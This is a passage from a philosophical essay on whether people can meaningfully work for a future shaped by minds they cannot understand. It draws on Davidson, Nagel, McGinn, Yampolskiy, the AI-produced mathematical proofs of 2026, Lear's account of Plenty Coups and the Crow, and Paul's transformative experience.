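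Davidson also considered a chain of languages. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian, even if no English speaker could translate Plutonian directly. A long enough chain would seem to lead to a language wholly alien to us. Davidson asked how we would know that a Saturnian was really translating Plutonian. If the Saturnian told us so, we might start to doubt our translation of Saturnian.

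That reply is weaker when people can check the early links. Suppose each generation of machines understands the one before it, and people can test the first few generations' translations against their own. They would then know what translation by these machines looks like and have some reason to trust reports from further along the chain. Each link that nobody could check would weaken that reason, but the first would not eliminate it.

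Artifacts can be evidence of a mind, as speech can. Before translating a word, the people who found the alien machine would have grounds to think that someone clever had built it. Davidson could answer that anyone who sees a cable as a means of carrying power has already partly interpreted its makers. That is a good answer, and it may show that we could never identify a mind about which we understood nothing. But we could still identify one whose engineering made sense to us and whose purposes did not, and no one in this debate needs a mind to be more opaque than that.

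### Nagel's reply

Thomas Nagel answered Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) with an analogy that *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines in detail. People with a permanent mental age of nine can never understand some truths, because they cannot acquire the concepts. If everyone on Earth were like that, one of them might suggest that some truths lay beyond them all, and he would be right. Nagel then imagined beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds that of these people. We can suppose that such beings exist and know things we could never conceive, just as one of these people could suppose it about us.

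Edward thinks Nagel doesn't answer Davidson's argument. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our reach, but Davidson knew he was departing from the natural view. He did so because of the argument from Tarski, which Nagel never discusses. Edward compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism only by explaining why people believe in free will.

His own example is more useful. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The others explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and show her how on the board, but she cannot follow. Tests show that she will never be able to follow such explanations except in easy positions. Yet she has the concepts she needs, since she knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are. So a language can contain the words for a truth that some of its speakers will never grasp.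 Davidson can therefore allow that superior beings know things we could never understand, as long as those things can be stated in our language.

On this reading, Davidson rules out minds with untranslatable concepts but allows minds whose reasoning is too difficult for us to follow. This is a fair defence of Davidson, but Nagel's analogy still counts against ruling out untranslatable concepts. Adults and people with a mental age of nine agree about weather, food, animals and most of what happens in the street. Anyone can see that the adults are talking to each other, and roughly where the others stop following. Davidson himself thought this kind of partial failure intelligible. Beings with concepts we could not acquire might likewise be able to talk to us about the weather.

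### Limits that come from a mind's construction

In a 1989 paper on the mind-body problem, Colin McGinn called a kind of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and we may be able to grasp properties that a monkey can't. A property that is closed to us can still be real and natural. McGinn's main example was whatever feature of the brain explains consciousness. When we look inward we find consciousness but not the brain, and when we examine a brain we never find what makes it conscious. He concluded that consciousness has a natural explanation that our minds are unable to understand.

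Daniel Dennett objected that monkeys understand neither questions about electrons nor the answers, whereas we do understand the question about consciousness. This is some evidence that we are not in the monkeys' position, but it is not decisive, because Edward's chess-playing child understood her own question about the resignation and could never understand the answer.

A more serious difficulty is that people cannot easily tell a problem that is closed to them from one they have not solved yet. McGinn's evidence comes from introspection and perception as they are now, but physicists have reached many concepts indirectly, through mathematics and instruments. People might also alter themselves. Edward notes that on Nagel's understanding of "us", anyone with dramatically improved mental faculties would no longer be one of us. The limit would then apply to present humans by definition, but perhaps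 not to their altered descendants.

Even if McGinn is right, his example shows that lacking a concept need not have much effect on what we value. Hardly anyone values being conscious less because no one knows how brains produce consciousness.

David Roden's *disconnection thesis*, which Simon cites in support of a break in history, is about independence rather than comprehension. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), Roden describes present humanity as part of a wider system that includes our technology, institutions and domesticated animals. Posthumans are descendants of this system, in a broad sense that includes machines, that have become able to live outside it, somewhat like domestic animals that have gone feral.

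A being can be disconnected in this sense and still be easy to understand. A colony of runaway mining robots that dug, repaired themselves and fled from people would be posthuman on Roden's definition, but a competent engineer might find them simple. And a mind that humans can't understand might not last a week without human power stations, in which case it would not be disconnected. So disconnection does not produce any of the four failures.

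Roden's separate argument about comprehension starts from the claim that we know of no constraint every possible mind must satisfy, not even that a being like us could interpret it. Perhaps, then, we could learn what posthumans are like only by making some or by becoming posthuman ourselves. He may be right that no philosopher can work out what posthuman minds would be like by reasoning alone. But our failure to find a constraint does not make strange minds likely, and posthumans might want familiar things such as shelter, company and electricity. Making some to find out would also be a bad experiment if nobody could undo it.

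### Yampolskiy on unexplainable machines

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats opacity as a limit on artificial intelligence in particular, most fully in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). His argument extends the one about Deep Blue to every subject. He argues that nobody could consistently predict the particular actions of a system smarter than any human, even knowing its goals. Anyone who could do so would be able to make the same decisions as the system and would therefore be as intelligent as it is, contradicting the assumption that it is smarter than any human.

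The claim that we cannot predict a smarter mind holds only for predicting all of its actions exactly. Arbital notes that a superhuman player of a simple enough game, such as noughts and crosses, may be entirely predictable because we already know the best moves. Many moves in harder games are predictable too, such as when a grandmaster has only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Yampolskiy accepts that we may be able to foresee that a system will reach its goal, as a spectator can foresee that Kasparov will win a chess game.

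His more original claim is that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to a human. Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan after weighing several hundred facts about her in combination, using billions of learned numbers. The bank can tell her that her income was too low, which is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything the system did, or it can give her all the numbers, which is accurate but no use to her.

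The weak point in Yampolskiy's argument is its demand for complete accuracy. Nobody has ever given a completely accurate explanation of why a bridge collapsed or why a friend moved to Lyon. We accept explanations that identify what made the difference. If an extra £5,000 a year would have got an applicant the loan, even if minor facts had been different, then "your income was too low" is a good explanation. The argument has force only when no such short explanation is even roughly true, because the decision depended on everything at once. That may happen with some systems, but we can find out how often only by studying them, not from a general proof that simplifications leave things out.

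### What people need to understand about their heirs

People routinely work for the benefit of others whose actions they cannot predict, as parents and founders of universities do. The Swedish crown did not foresee that people would hike among the trees it planted on Visingsö, but their walks still gave the planting some worth. The practical future therefore depends on whether someone has reason to think that unforeseen outcomes will tend to be good, not on whether they can predict those outcomes.

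Reasoning that is too long to follow does little more damage. Damien Sullivan remarked in the discussion among Finney and colleagues that people were already saying no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, and nobody refuses to help build an airport for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, since different engineers understand different parts of the aircraft and can check one another's work. If nobody could check a machine's reasoning, people would lose a way of finding out whether its actions served its stated aims. Such a future would be riskier to work for, but the work would still have a point if the aims were good and the machine did serve them.

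People who work for a later world usually want something to go well in it, so their reason to do so is directly threatened if its inhabitants have aims we would not think worth having. If those inhabitants cared only about counting blades of grass, a composer would have no reason to leave them her scores. She might still want them to be content rather than miserable, and she could have a reason to leave them healthy grass to count. Cruel inhabitants would be worse, and would give people a reason to prevent that future.

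Concepts that we cannot acquire are a threat only in certain places. If the heirs' physics is beyond us but they love their children, we know enough to wish them well. It is different if they could state their aims only in those concepts, because then we could not tell whether the aims were worth having, and a bare report might mislead us. A young child who hears that adults spend whole evenings talking, with no games, may well conclude that they lead sad lives. She would be wrong, and for a reason she cannot yet understand. (Whether anyone can reasonably hope for a good that she lacks the concepts for is a further question.)

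Humans in a world run by opaque minds could still judge how their rulers' actions affected them, as tenants can tell that a roof leaks without understanding the company that owns the building. They would be in a better position than a spectator who does not know the rules of a game. Someone who cleans up a river today could expect these people to be glad of it, whatever their rulers were thinking. If opaque minds were all that remained, she would first need to know whether a clean river made any difference to them.

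## Mathematics that no person understands

In mathematics, people already have to decide how to treat reasoning that nobody has followed from beginning to end. AI systems produced hundreds of new proofs in the autumn of 2026, and one was so long that the mathematician who announced it did not yet understand all of it. Some of his colleagues have asked what their work is for if machines can prove theorems that people cannot follow, and the answer depends on what mathematicians were producing before AI systems began proving theorems.

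### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

The American geometer William Thurston thought that mathematicians produce understanding. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he rejected the question of how mathematicians prove theorems, because asking it assumes that progress consists of proving them. He preferred to ask how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics". He suggested defining mathematicians as the people who do this, and mathematics as what they study. He saw that this was almost circular, but thought the circularity might belong to the subject, since mathematicians develop better ways of thinking and then study what these let them see.

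A person can verify a proof without understanding why the result is true. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². The rule holds for *n* = 1. If it holds for *n*, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)², so it also holds for *n* + 1. A reader can check each of these steps and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares. The connection is visible in a square of dots with *n* dots on each side. Adding a border along two adjacent sides takes *n* dots for each side and one for the corner, so each new odd number turns a square into the next larger square.

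Thurston had a personal reason for writing his essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published a paper against speculative mathematics, and one of their examples was his work on three-dimensional spaces, which they called "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that a mathematician of extraordinary power should be careful about assuming that others need no more than he does. That was a fair warning in a dispute about insight without enough proof. Mathematicians in 2026 have the opposite problem, proof without enough insight, and Thurston's essay is easier to apply to it.

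### Proofs that only a computer has checked

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would be the smallest. Appel and Haken showed that this map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They used the computer to show, for each arrangement, that a map containing it needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map that needs five.

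Anyone can follow this outline, but it doesn't explain why all the arrangements turn out the same way. Thurston thought this lack of explanation had bothered people, and that the controversy over the proof came less from doubt about the theorem than from a continuing wish to understand it.

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer stacks oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined about 250 pages of text with a lot of computer code and data. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computing. Hales therefore organised a project to write out the whole proof in a form that software could verify, which took until 2014. This gave people better grounds for believing the conjecture without giving them a simpler explanation of why it is true.

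Most mathematicians now use Lean for such checks, a program that began at Microsoft in the early 2010s. Someone has to write the theorem and each step of its proof as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small section of Lean called the kernel then uses basic logical axioms to look for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. The kernel only applies rules to symbols, so a proof can pass even if no one understands why the theorem holds.

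A person still has to understand the *statement*, or the code may prove something other than what everyone wanted to know. Checking can also improve understanding. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, asked Lean users to test one of his proofs because, according to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the field well enough to vouch for it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that he wanted them to clarify the argument as well as confirm it.

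### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, drawing on the company's repository, reports that OpenAI had set the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 families of related results. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

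About 42% of the main results OpenAI published in October had a Lean proof, which a computer can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results had appeared without full verification. In August, OpenAI had published only ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026).

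The first errors came to light within a day. OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. The company says its own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

Independent mathematicians confirmed little in the weeks after the release. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that the advisory group of mathematicians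 OpenAI consulted confirmed the results. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group did not endorse the findings.

Many readers could not follow the papers at all. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of them as AI slop. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was kinder, and noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than before.

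These complaints are mostly about bad writing. Human authors also write unreadable papers, and editors ask for a rewrite. The manuscripts are therefore weak evidence that machines reason in ways people could never follow.

A formal proof does not necessarily help someone read the paper it comes with. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who worked through the paper would have learned an argument that Lean had not checked, and the checked argument existed only as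 code.

### Seventeen million lines

A more recent case comes closest to a proof beyond human understanding. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved this with Claude, the company's AI model. Instead of an ordinary paper, he released about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof-checking program. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the program and its mathematical library, certified the proof after running several independent checkers and confirmed that the statement in the code was Riemann's.

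Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he published the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Someone who read a thousand lines of the code an hour, an unrealistically fast pace, would need about eight and a half years of full-time work to finish. So for a short while, people had excellent grounds to believe the Riemann Hypothesis, but nobody could fully explain why it was true.

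The proof also bears on one of the results OpenAI claimed in October, that the same function has no zeros with a real part greater than 7/8. Under Riemann's hypothesis, the relevant zeros all have a real part of exactly 1/2, so if the hypothesis is true, OpenAI's weaker claim is true as well. But OpenAI's argument for the claim could still be bad, and a mathematician who had hoped to learn something from it would still have to read it.

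Even so, the Riemann proof does not appear to come from an opaque mind. Alpöge could already partly explain how it works in his announcement, much of which thezvi reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He describes the proof as a descendant of an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem, and he singles out one of Claude's suggestions as a surprise that other specialists will appreciate. He also expects the proof to be drastically simplified.

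Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions of the proof with Claude's help, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000, which a reader would finish in two weeks at the same impossible pace. Alpöge had also claimed that the written proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke.

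Shortening the code does not explain the proof. Formal proofs are usually much longer than human ones, and the ratio between their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). The length of a piece of code does not show how hard its ideas are. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who checked the compact version, is using AI systems to help him write an account of the ideas for human readers. The account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. If he or others complete it, the obstacle will have been the length of the reasoning, not concepts that people cannot acquire.

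### What mathematicians think they have lost

The mathematicians who spoke about these events disagree, and some are ambivalent. Alpöge wrote that it was natural to feel an ending and that he had lost "a principal guiding light", but he also saw the start of something far greater across science. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the October release had opened a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. On the day of the Navier–Stokes announcement, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, told Mint for *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems* that he did not want to say it was all over, "but I certainly don't want to say it's not all over".

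Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, compared the experience to that of a man who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest and suddenly finds a huge resort next door, with a helipad and heated pools. The comparison fits someone who valued the forest mainly as a test of skill better than it fits someone who wanted to know the forest, because a resort guest learns nothing about the plants.

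*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Aaronson's story about his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her. When the October manuscripts included a proof, the couple's nine-year-old son told her that she had "got cooked".

Whether the boy was right depends on what she wanted, which isn't in the story. If a mathematician mainly wants a conjecture settled, she can be glad of a correct proof from any source, as a cancer researcher can be glad that someone else found the cure. If she wants to see why the conjecture is true, she needs an explanation, and a machine's proof may bring her closer to one. If she wanted to be the first to prove it, she has lost that chance for good, though she could have lost it to a human rival too. These distinctions are inferred from the ways people can care about a problem, and Aaronson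 doesn't draw them himself.

Terence Tao of UCLA has a worry that a good explanation would not remove. In a March interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, he said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or new connections between fields. In September he warned that a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project reaches its potential (quoted in Willison, 2026). People may then stop sharing promising ideas. Tao also circulated a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics that asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and called for a science centred on human understanding.

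A single person can have a similar effect. In his 1994 essay, Thurston recalled that after he quickly proved theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, other mathematicians began to leave the field and warn students away from it, although plenty remained to be done. He concluded that he had given people results without giving them a way into the subject. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more effort helping others think as he did. This is some comfort to mathematicians in 2026, since the damage came from how he presented the results rather than from the proofs themselves. But Thurston was able to repair the damage because he was one person and chose to slow down.

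Others see a division of labour between mathematicians and machines. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) starts from Thurston's observation that mathematicians often sense what is true long before they can prove it, and asks how to make such hunches reliable. A mathematician with a good hunch could let a machine look for the proof and let Lean check it. That would suit people who enjoy guessing well, but it would be worse for the many who learn to guess by struggling with proofs, because their guessing might suffer if they stopped.

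In 2012 Thurston said that mathematics "only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding", according to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019). He was talking about people, so applying his words to nonhuman heirs goes further than he did. But if machines taught one another and found some proofs more illuminating than others, they would be doing most of what he valued. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis stored on a disk on a planet without minds would not meet his standard, even if a computer had checked it many times.

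### Ted Chiang's human scientists

The American writer Ted Chiang imagined a world in which ordinary humans never catch up with enhanced people called metahumans. His very short story "Catching crumbs from the table", which *Nature* published in 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal for humans. Metahumans do all the original research and share it through a neural link that ordinary humans cannot use. Nobody has submitted original work to the journal for 25 years. Human scientists now interpret the metahumans' work by studying translations of their papers, taking their devices apart to find out how they work, and pointing instruments at their laboratories.

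The editorial defends this work against critics who call it a waste of time, like research into smelting bronze by people who can easily get steel. It replies that the comparison would fit better if humans were competing with metahumans, which they are not in an age of plenty. It also argues that interpretation still adds to what humans know, and that humans may spot uses metahumans have missed, because metahumans tend not to notice human concerns.

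By Thurston's standard, Chiang's interpreters would still be doing the work of mathematicians if they studied metahuman proofs, because they would be advancing human understanding. As far as understanding goes, that seems right. Euclid knew more than two thousand years ago why there are infinitely many primes, and a student who grasps it for the first time today loses nothing by coming after him. But the interpreters could never add to what the metahumans already know, and a scientist who had hoped to do that would have reason to be sad even if she enjoyed her work.

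Chiang's scientists also depend on whatever scraps reach them. Rubinstein is better off, since he has the whole proof and can ask the AI systems for as many explanations as he likes, although he has to check them. A truly opaque mind would leave people worse off than Chiang's scientists, because it might give them a proof of a statement whose definitions no human could understand. Lean could check the proof, and people would know that the statement was true without knowing what it meant. None of the results of 2026 is like that, and a good student can learn what the Riemann hypothesis says within a few weeks.

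## Acting for a good one cannot understand

If the proof-checking program Lean has checked a proof, people have good grounds to believe a theorem that none of them understands. No program can check whether a future is good, so someone who works for a future whose goods she lacks the concepts to understand needs other grounds for believing it will be good. In *Radical Hope* (2006), the American philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear looked for such grounds in the history of the Crow, a people of the American West who lived by hunting buffalo until late in the nineteenth century. The book is about what one Crow leader did when that way of life ended.

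### What Plenty Coups said

Plenty Coups, the last great traditional chief of the Crow, told his life story in old age to Frank Linderman, a white writer in Montana, who published it in 1930. He talked readily about war and horse-stealing but would say almost nothing about his life on the reservation. He said that his people lost heart when the buffalo disappeared and never got it back, and that "after this nothing happened."

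In his review of the book for The New York Review of Books, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explains that Lear asks how the sentence could be literally true, setting aside the obvious reading that Plenty Coups was depressed. Lear's answer depends on the practice of counting coups, from which Plenty Coups got his English name. A coup was a recognised kind of feat in war. The Point's *On Preservation* lists striking an enemy with a stick, taking his weapons while he was alive, and stealing a horse tied up in his camp. A warrior could also plant his coup-stick in the ground, after which he had to hold that spot or die.

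Lear thinks the practice mattered so much because the Crow had no fixed borders. They followed the herds, and wherever they went they had to make their rivals acknowledge their claim to the animals. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited them about a century before Taylor wrote, found war in every part of their lives. Girls as well as boys got their names from a famous man's exploits, and people prayed mainly for success in battle.

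After the Crow moved to the reservation, nobody could count coups. Lear explains this kind of impossibility by comparing it to ordering in a restaurant. If a customer orders a buffalo burger and the waiter tells her that there are no more buffalo, she has still ordered, but she has failed to get what she wanted. If restaurants disappeared long ago, she can say the same words to a stranger, but nothing she says will count as ordering. Similarly, a Crow man could still push a stick into the ground, but he could no longer plant a coup-stick, or even fail at planting one. Taking a neighbouring tribe's horse was now a matter for the police. Things still happened, but none of them was an achievement or a failure by the only standards people had. The medicine woman Pretty Shield told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

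Taylor adds that most modern people could not easily lose so much at once. A violinist whose concert halls all closed could still be a good wife or join a political movement. A Crow father still had sons, but he could no longer teach them to be warriors, as he had expected to.

### A hope without a clear object

Someone who hopes for rain knows what she wants but not whether she will get it. Lear calls a hope *radical* if the person also cannot yet say what she hopes for, because her hope is for "a future goodness that transcends the current ability to understand what it is". He describes radical hope elsewhere in the book, in a line quoted in Metapsychology's *Radical Hope*, as a hope of coming back to life "in a form that is not yet intelligible".

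Plenty Coups traced his hope to a dream he had at nine. As Shuvera recounts in *The Chickadee Dream* (2017), he saw a storm knock down every tree in a forest except one, where a chickadee lived. The Crow thought of this small bird as a good listener that learned from others. Plenty Coups told the elders his dream, and the wisest of them, Yellow-Bear, took it to mean that white people would take over the country and the buffalo would vanish. Yellow-Bear said that the tribes that had fought the whites had all lost, but that by listening as the chickadee does, the Crow might escape defeat and keep their lands.

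The Crow could not learn from the dream what a good life would be like afterwards, yet Plenty Coups based definite choices on it. He led his people into farming. He allied them with the United States against the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho, and later said they did so not out of love for the white man but because it was the only course that might save their country. He encouraged young people to go to university: "If we learn what he knows, he can never oppress us again." In the early twentieth century he took several delegations to Washington, which helped the Crow keep control of large territories.

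He made all of these choices to secure things he understood. The Crow would need land, each other's company and a knowledge of American law whatever form their later life took. The hope was a reason to secure these things for a life nobody could yet describe. It guided action through goods that the Crow already had concepts for, and it is hard to see how else it could have guided anyone.

Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to say whether he or Plenty Coups was right, but argues that Plenty Coups was brave in a new sense. Aristotle placed courage between cowardice and rashness, and a man who can no longer fight is still capable of both. He can be too frightened to look at his situation, or he can throw his life away because defiance feels better than thinking. Taylor goes further and concludes that Plenty Coups saw his situation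 more accurately than Sitting Bull did. He also doubts that anyone can keep hoping for a good they cannot understand without faith in something, whether God, history or human resilience. The Crow believed that God protected them, so their case doesn't show whether such hope would last without that belief.

### Doubts about the story

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Lear had conflated two kinds of loss. In *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009), he calls a way of life *impossible* if people can no longer live it, and *unintelligible* if they can no longer see why anyone would want to. A man whose beloved leaves him longs to have her back, while a man who has fallen out of love cannot imagine what he saw in her and would be embarrassed if she returned. Both of Lear's restaurant cases are examples of impossibility, since people can miss restaurants. Dreyfus says eating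 buffalo burgers would become unintelligible only if their greatest admirer became a vegetarian who found them disgusting. He asks whether Plenty Coups, when he laid his coup-stick in the grave of the Unknown Soldier, meant that heroic fighting was over or that he no longer understood why men had fought over territory and scalped one another.

Plenty Coups probably meant the former, since an old man who enjoys telling stories about horse raids still sees their appeal. Lear (2009), in *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman*, answers that the breakdown was in *practical* intelligibility, and that people overlook it because they think of understanding as theoretical. A Crow grandfather could still explain what counting coups had been, but he could not use the idea to decide what to do that afternoon. This answer preserves Lear's account of the Crow, but it makes them a less exact parallel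 for people whose heirs are opaque minds, because the Crow thoroughly understood the concepts they could no longer use, whereas nobody has ever had the concepts of an opaque mind.

There are also historical reasons for caution. In the fuller passage that Shuvera quotes, Plenty Coups then tells Linderman, "you know that part of my life as well as I do". Linderman had come to Montana in 1885, the year after the government confined the Crow to the reservation, so Plenty Coups may have seen no reason to describe what Linderman had seen for himself. According to Toole, Plenty Coups was also speaking through a translator, which makes it risky to rest much on four English words. He also had an active public life. He testified before Congress, and Time reported that he urged his young men to enlist when the United States went to war with Germany.

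Lear accepts that he cannot settle what Plenty Coups meant. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he says he was asking only what the chief *might* have meant if he was trying to say something true. The idea of radical hope is still tenable as a philosopher's proposal, but not as the testimony of someone who had lived through the loss.

Joseph Medicine Crow's case raises a harder factual question. While serving in Europe in the Second World War, he drove off the enemy's horses with a war whoop, and fought a German soldier hand to hand but let him go when the man cried out for his mother. When he came home in 1946 and told the elders, they replied, "You have completed the four deeds", according to the South China Morning Post's *Last Crow war chief leaves his mark*. The National Park Service's *Joseph Medicine Crow* confirms that these deeds met the requirements for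 a chief. Lear had written that once intertribal warfare was over, "nothing can count as counting coups". Sixty years after it ended, some Crow elders evidently thought that deeds in a war on another continent did count. Lear could reply that they had stretched the old concept to fit a new kind of war, but they could do that only if the concept had survived.

### Who decides what the hope was for

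Lear later saw the Crow do something similar. The Field Museum in Chicago put on its first exhibition with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders, who had struggled for a year over how to design it and over who would make which decisions. At a ceremony at the end of a parade, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear thinks Plenty Coups could never have imagined this use of the phrase, but would have understood it if he had lived to hear it.

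The Crow survived to say this, and they decided for themselves what counted as a continuation of their old life. Those who hoped without understanding and those who later understood were all Crow, so the hope could prove right by the Crow's own standards. If opaque minds replace humanity, no human will be left to acquire the missing concepts and confirm that the outcome is what her ancestors had hoped for.

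An essay on AI in The Point reaches a similar conclusion. It warns that machines could empty concepts such as merit of their meaning, as the reservation did with coups, and questions whether radical hope would help in the worst case. The Crow lost a particular set of ethical concepts, whereas posthumanists would give up the intellect, imagination and practical reasoning that allow people to have shared ethical concepts at all. The essay therefore recommends preserving existing concepts now instead of hoping that something like them will reappear. This seems right for anyone who hopes that *people* will find a new way to live, but it doesn't address the hope that some other kind of mind will have a good life in its own way.

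Humans in a world run by opaque minds would be more like the Crow. They could still create new concepts, perhaps of a kind of dignity that does not depend on running the world. But Plenty Coups could send young people to learn what the whites knew and use it against them in Washington. Nobody can learn what an opaque mind knows, so these humans could share his hope but would lack one of his best ways of acting on it.

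### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a related problem about individual lives in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her best-known example, you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like.

Paul argues that the usual method of choosing rationally fails here. That method multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. But much of the value of a way of life depends on what it is like to live it. If you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one, you cannot assign that value beforehand. Becoming one would also change what you care about, so even if you could assign the values, you would have to decide whether your present or later preferences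 should count. She thinks the ordinary choice to have a first child raises both problems.

She suggests that you can choose for the sake of discovery, by asking whether you want to find out what the new life is like and who you would become, rather than whether you would enjoy it.

Critics reply that people can often judge the value of an experience without imagining it. If nearly everyone who has had a certain operation is glad of it, a patient has good evidence that she will be glad too. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued that a person can treat her own future values as another uncertainty and weigh the possibilities by such evidence. Other people's reports are a good guide to the taste of an unfamiliar fruit, but they are less reliable when the experience changes what people value, because people may then be glad whatever they chose. Elizabeth Harman gives the example of a girl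 who has a baby much too young. Years later she loves her child and is glad she had him, but that does not show that waiting would have been a mistake.

The difficulty about imagination mostly disappears when the life is someone else's. A vet doesn't know what it is like to navigate by smell, but she can still tell whether a dog is in pain and treat it. She relies on dogs' behaviour, their anatomy and what has helped other dogs. We can't observe the behaviour of beings who do not yet exist, but that is a shortage of evidence rather than a limit on imagination.

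The difficulty about changing values does carry over, and it gets worse. You have some reason to care about the vampire you would become simply because she is you, but that reason doesn't extend to heirs with other values. Their satisfaction with the world they inherit is no better evidence than the young mother's gladness, since almost any heirs would prefer a world run according to their own values. Paul's remedy fails here too, because a person working for a world she will never see cannot be doing it to find out what living there is like.

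### Uncertainties that cancel and uncertainties that do not

The lack of evidence about distant beings is part of a wider problem that philosophers call *cluelessness*, in which we have no adequate grounds to judge which of two acts has the better long-run consequences. James Lenman gave the standard example in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). A bandit named Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC and, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a remote ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

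Richard could not have known this, and Lenman thinks most people are in much the same position most of the time. Even a small delay can change who is born, and the consequences continue for as long as there are descendants. The consequences anyone can foresee are tiny by comparison. Lenman took this as an argument against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its overall results. He thought Richard had a good reason to spare the woman, but that the reason could not have been that history as a whole would go better.

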